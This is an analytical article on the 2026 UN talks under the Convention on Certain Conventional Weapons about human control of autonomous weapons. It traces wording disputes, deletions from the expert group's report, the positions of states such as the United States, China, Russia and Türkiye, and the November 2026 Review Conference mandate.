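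### Where the word "human" belongs

In March, the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). At the final session, which began on 31 August, the chair suggested changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel welcomed the change because the original phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously.

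In the new word order, "human" describes only the judgement. Pakistan warned that readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. The British delegation gave this concern some support by arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require. A runtime assurance monitor, for example, is a control that no person operates during an attack.

The chair answered part of the objection by adding to the text that human beings exercise the control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh and Nigeria feared that "indirectly" would excuse nominal involvement. Their concern was reasonable, because a decision an engineer made years before an attack is also a form of indirect control.

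### Judgement before launch or control during the attack

A harder question was whether people have done enough once they judge an attack lawful and launch the weapon. The chair's wording allowed people to exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that using the weapon will comply with the law. Norway objected that this made a decision before activation sufficient in every case. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take constant care, so they may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

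Pakistan distinguished between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. Suppose a commander checks that a stretch of farmland is empty, then sends a munition with no radio link to operate there for two hours. After ninety minutes, a school bus arrives. The commander acted with care but has no capacity to intervene. Ireland proposed requiring that people remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates, and this commander would not meet that requirement.

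Singapore replied that Ireland's wording implied constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer abort the attack, and that an autonomous weapon's software might still abort it after that. Israel thought that even the chair's wording went too far, because it might require a human determination for each use.

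Norway gave the most convincing answer. If the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment, but they don't need constant direct control. On this reading, a ship's gun could fire by itself for a few seconds, because nobody would have to make a new legal judgement in that time. The munition over the farmland would be unacceptable if civilians were likely to return. The ICRC similarly read existing law as requiring control over a weapon's effects in each attack, but not always direct control over the weapon itself.

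### Obligations or examples

Delegations also disagreed about whether the practical measures were obligatory. Canada did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to introduce them with the phrase "can include, where appropriate". The ICRC insisted that every measure was necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. It argued that the measures set no thresholds, already reflected military practice, and in two cases required only that a user be able to do something.

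The chair's introductory wording made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway called "quite clever". Pakistan accepted it, reasoning that if states could not make the list mandatory, they should at least not make it optional. The ambiguity helped the talks progress, but it also means two governments could accept the same paragraph and disagree about whether a weapon must have a means of deactivation.

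The chair had also dropped the limit on the number of engagements from his suggested text. Denmark welcomed this. Norway accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" covered such a limit, but wanted it stated explicitly again. It argued that requiring new authorisation after a certain number of engagements is a very practical way to keep a weapon's actions in line with its commander's intent. For a faulty drone with 12 missiles and no link, a limit of two engagements would prevent ten wrong strikes.

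The ICRC failed to get another limit restored in the chair's suggestions. An earlier version of the rolling text had allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as warships. Without that limit, a commander can also send a weapon against objects that are military only because of how they are used, such as pickup trucks.

Israel asked for a rule that would instead let a weapon modify its mission parameters unless the change would violate humanitarian law, arguing that lawful updates might occur within preset limits without a person taking part. This would be reasonable for a change of route inside the search area. But as a general rule, it would require the weapon to identify which changes are unlawful, and engineers have no formula for that.

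### China's position in 2026

China told the session that human control should be at the core of the text and that judgement is already part of control. It supported the proposal by several African states, Pakistan and Mexico to return to the phrase "human judgment and control". China was therefore closer to the campaigners on the general principle than the United States was.

It was much less demanding about the practical measures. It wanted to keep the limit on types of targets but objected to those on scale, duration and area, because armies can respect the principle of distinction in different ways in different battles. It feared that a ban on changing parameters after activation would amount to constant human control and prevent people from authorising a weapon's actions reliably in advance. It also called the word "responsible" in "responsible chain of command" subjective, but offered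 to be flexible about it.

The most striking change was in China's position on stopping a weapon after activation. Its 2022 working paper counted a weapon as acceptable only if people could suspend it at any time. In 2026 China proposed that developers should incorporate "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" only "as needed", and pointed out that some small weapons deactivate themselves when they lose their connection. Automatic deactivation protects civilians when the enemy jams the link, but it does not help if the link works and an operator notices a mistake. China's 2018 argument for human-machine interaction was strongest in that second case.

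### Deletions in the last two days

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft with a whole paragraph removed. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other matters. According to that day's United Nations transcript, some delegations could not accept the word "shall" in that paragraph because it implied a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis and warned that further dilution could jeopardize the whole package.

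Further dilution followed. The Group adopted its report on the night of 4 to 5 September. The official date is the 4th, and the chair had suggested that delegates "stop the clock" when they adjourned that afternoon. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. It reports that the final version lost its references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to four properties of the weapons:

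- predictability, which lets people foresee what a weapon will do;
- reliability, which means that it does the same thing consistently;
- explainability, which lets people find out why it acted as it did; and
- traceability, which lets investigators follow a result back to the decisions and data behind it.

Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition, had argued that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without these properties. Some delegations said that the passage's terms had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law, so the chair had tried to save it by clarifying them. According to his later summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a more general requirement remains, that people must be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

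That requirement restores part of what the Group deleted, because nobody can understand the anticipated effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. It does much less to replace traceability, because a commander can understand a weapon before launch without keeping any record of the attack. If the weapon then struck a clinic, investigators would have little evidence to examine.

Human Rights Watch also reports that the text now refers only to humanitarian law instead of all international law. The chair describes the text's scope as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is somewhat broader. Norway had said during the talks that it understood similar American wording to cover human rights law to the extent that such law applies in war. By contrast, the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, explicitly names human rights law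 as applying to autonomous weapons.

### Why some governments resist binding rules

The American position is based on Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Mako and Al-Thani, American delegates repeatedly argue that humanitarian law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that fixed standards would handicap forces whose enemies ignore them. They also argue that people remain accountable in any case, because commanders set the mission, operators monitor it and lawyers review the weapon. The appropriate level of judgement varies, since a defence against drones may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city.

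The point about variation is sound, and the UN drafts allowed for it by making control depend on context. The fear of a handicap is a good reason for a state not to accept limits that its rivals do not, but a weaker reason to reject a treaty, which would also bind rivals that joined it. Those rivals might still cheat undetected. Mako and Al-Thani add that a rigid rule could keep operators in "constant manual mode". The July draft would not have required this, because it made clear that human judgement and control need not mean constant direct control.

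Mako and Al-Thani also describe the American standard more strictly than its wording suggests. They write that in practice commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override the system when necessary. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, reads the standard as one that a decision to launch can satisfy. Mako and Al-Thani themselves conclude that without stronger safeguards, such as minimum review procedures, the standard could become more formal than substantive.

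Russia also regards existing law as sufficient. It told the conference's preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons have major advantages that could reduce harm. It called human control an important part of complying with the law, but said that each state should choose its "specific forms and methods". A state could then count a single decision at launch as human control, and no other government could object that it had broken a common rule.

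Türkiye joined the consensus with a long reservation, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. In its view, the word "must" in the report only restates obligations that each state already has. This matters because Türkiye never joined Additional Protocol I, the source of the written duty to review new weapons. It also understands that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase. Nor, in its view, does anyone have to share source code or training data. Türkiye opposes using the Group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. If other governments read the report this way, it will change very little about how they use autonomous weapons.

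### The case for negotiations

Supporters of a treaty think existing law leaves too much to interpretation. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law, and said more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the open issues. Bangladesh argued that states limit weapons when limits serve their security better than the weapons do, and that technology might overtake the agreement the Group had reached.

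The ICRC (2026) wanted any binding instrument to keep the elements in the draft and add two rules. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and the second would limit all others to targets that are military objectives by nature. Stop Killer Robots also seeks a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. The coalition told the March session in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully accountable without meaningful human control, and that users need a functional understanding of a weapon to control it meaningfully.

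In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text. By the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 are about 55% of the CCW's 128 parties, but this majority means little because a single party can block a decision.

Support was broader in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and decides by vote. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Assembly includes many states outside the CCW, its resolutions do not bind states, and an "instrument" need not be a treaty, so the vote does not show that all 163 governments want a treaty immediately.

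### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The GGE had asked the conference to endorse the elements and decide how to continue. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, as Khaama Press reports, and around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

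Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Delegates reached a compromise only after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The compromise gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

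This goes further than the previous mandate, under which the experts formulated only elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. But António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and the new mandate does not commit them to one in 2028 either. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, warned in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

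States that want a treaty could try to avoid a veto. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. Seventy parties would be enough to call it, but opponents could still insist that the conference adopt the protocol by consensus. States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. South Africa, which wants negotiations, and South Korea warned against dividing the work among several forums. South Korea also stressed the need to include all the major states.

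### Means of control in the adopted text

The provision on mission parameters is the only practical measure in the July draft that was clearly dropped. Türkiye's statement shows that it was still in the text a few hours before the adoption. A week later, France listed the missing elements as limits on a weapon's ability to modify its mission parameters, legal reviews of modified systems, technical details of testing, and practical steps to ensure accountability.

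The evidence about the other measures is less direct. The chair and Italy said that the report contains measures to put control and judgement into practice. Neither France nor Human Rights Watch listed the chain of command, the limits on targets, time and area, or the ability to deactivate a weapon among the losses, so these measures probably remain in some form. However, Panama complained that the report lacks some practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, so the wording of these measures may be weaker than it was in July.

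| Means of control | Position in the adopted report |
|---|---|
| Control and human judgement | Required, but people may exercise control indirectly |
| Legal review before use | Required to the extent of each state's existing obligations; no rule for modified weapons |
| Understanding of the weapon's effects | Required, but without the four deleted properties |
| Responsible chain of command | Probably included |
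| Limits on targets, time and area | Probably included, without figures |
| Limit on the number of engagements | Uncertain, because the chair had folded it into "scale" |
| Ability to deactivate the weapon | Probably included |
| Approval of each strike | Not required |
| Constant supervision | Not required |
| Only people may change mission parameters | Omitted |
| Detailed rules on testing | Omitted |
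| Ban on weapons that target people | Omitted |

The report has no legal force of its own, so "required" here means only that governments accepted its wording. They agreed to prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law, but existing law already forbids using them.

The removal of the rule on mission parameters matters most for weapons that adapt during an attack. Suppose a commander sends a munition to attack radars in a ten-kilometre square and it finds none. Under the July draft, a person would have had to approve any extension of the search beyond the square. The adopted report contains no specific rule against the munition extending the search by itself, although the commander would still have to judge the likely effects before the attack. A commander can prevent such an extension by fixing the boundary in verified software, but the report leaves that choice to each state.

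The characterisation also excludes systems that engage only a specific target or group of targets that people have already determined. In a debate recorded in another United Nations transcript, Ireland called this exclusion a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon travels. For example, planners might identify a column of tanks, and refugees might join it before the weapon arrives. Brazil proposed adding a reference to time and circumstances, while Bangladesh wanted people to determine each individual target in a group. Under the chair's reading, which depends on what a system can do, the exclusion covers only weapons that cannot choose their own targets from a class. The text does not apply to such a weapon however long it flies, so only the general law of war would protect the refugees.
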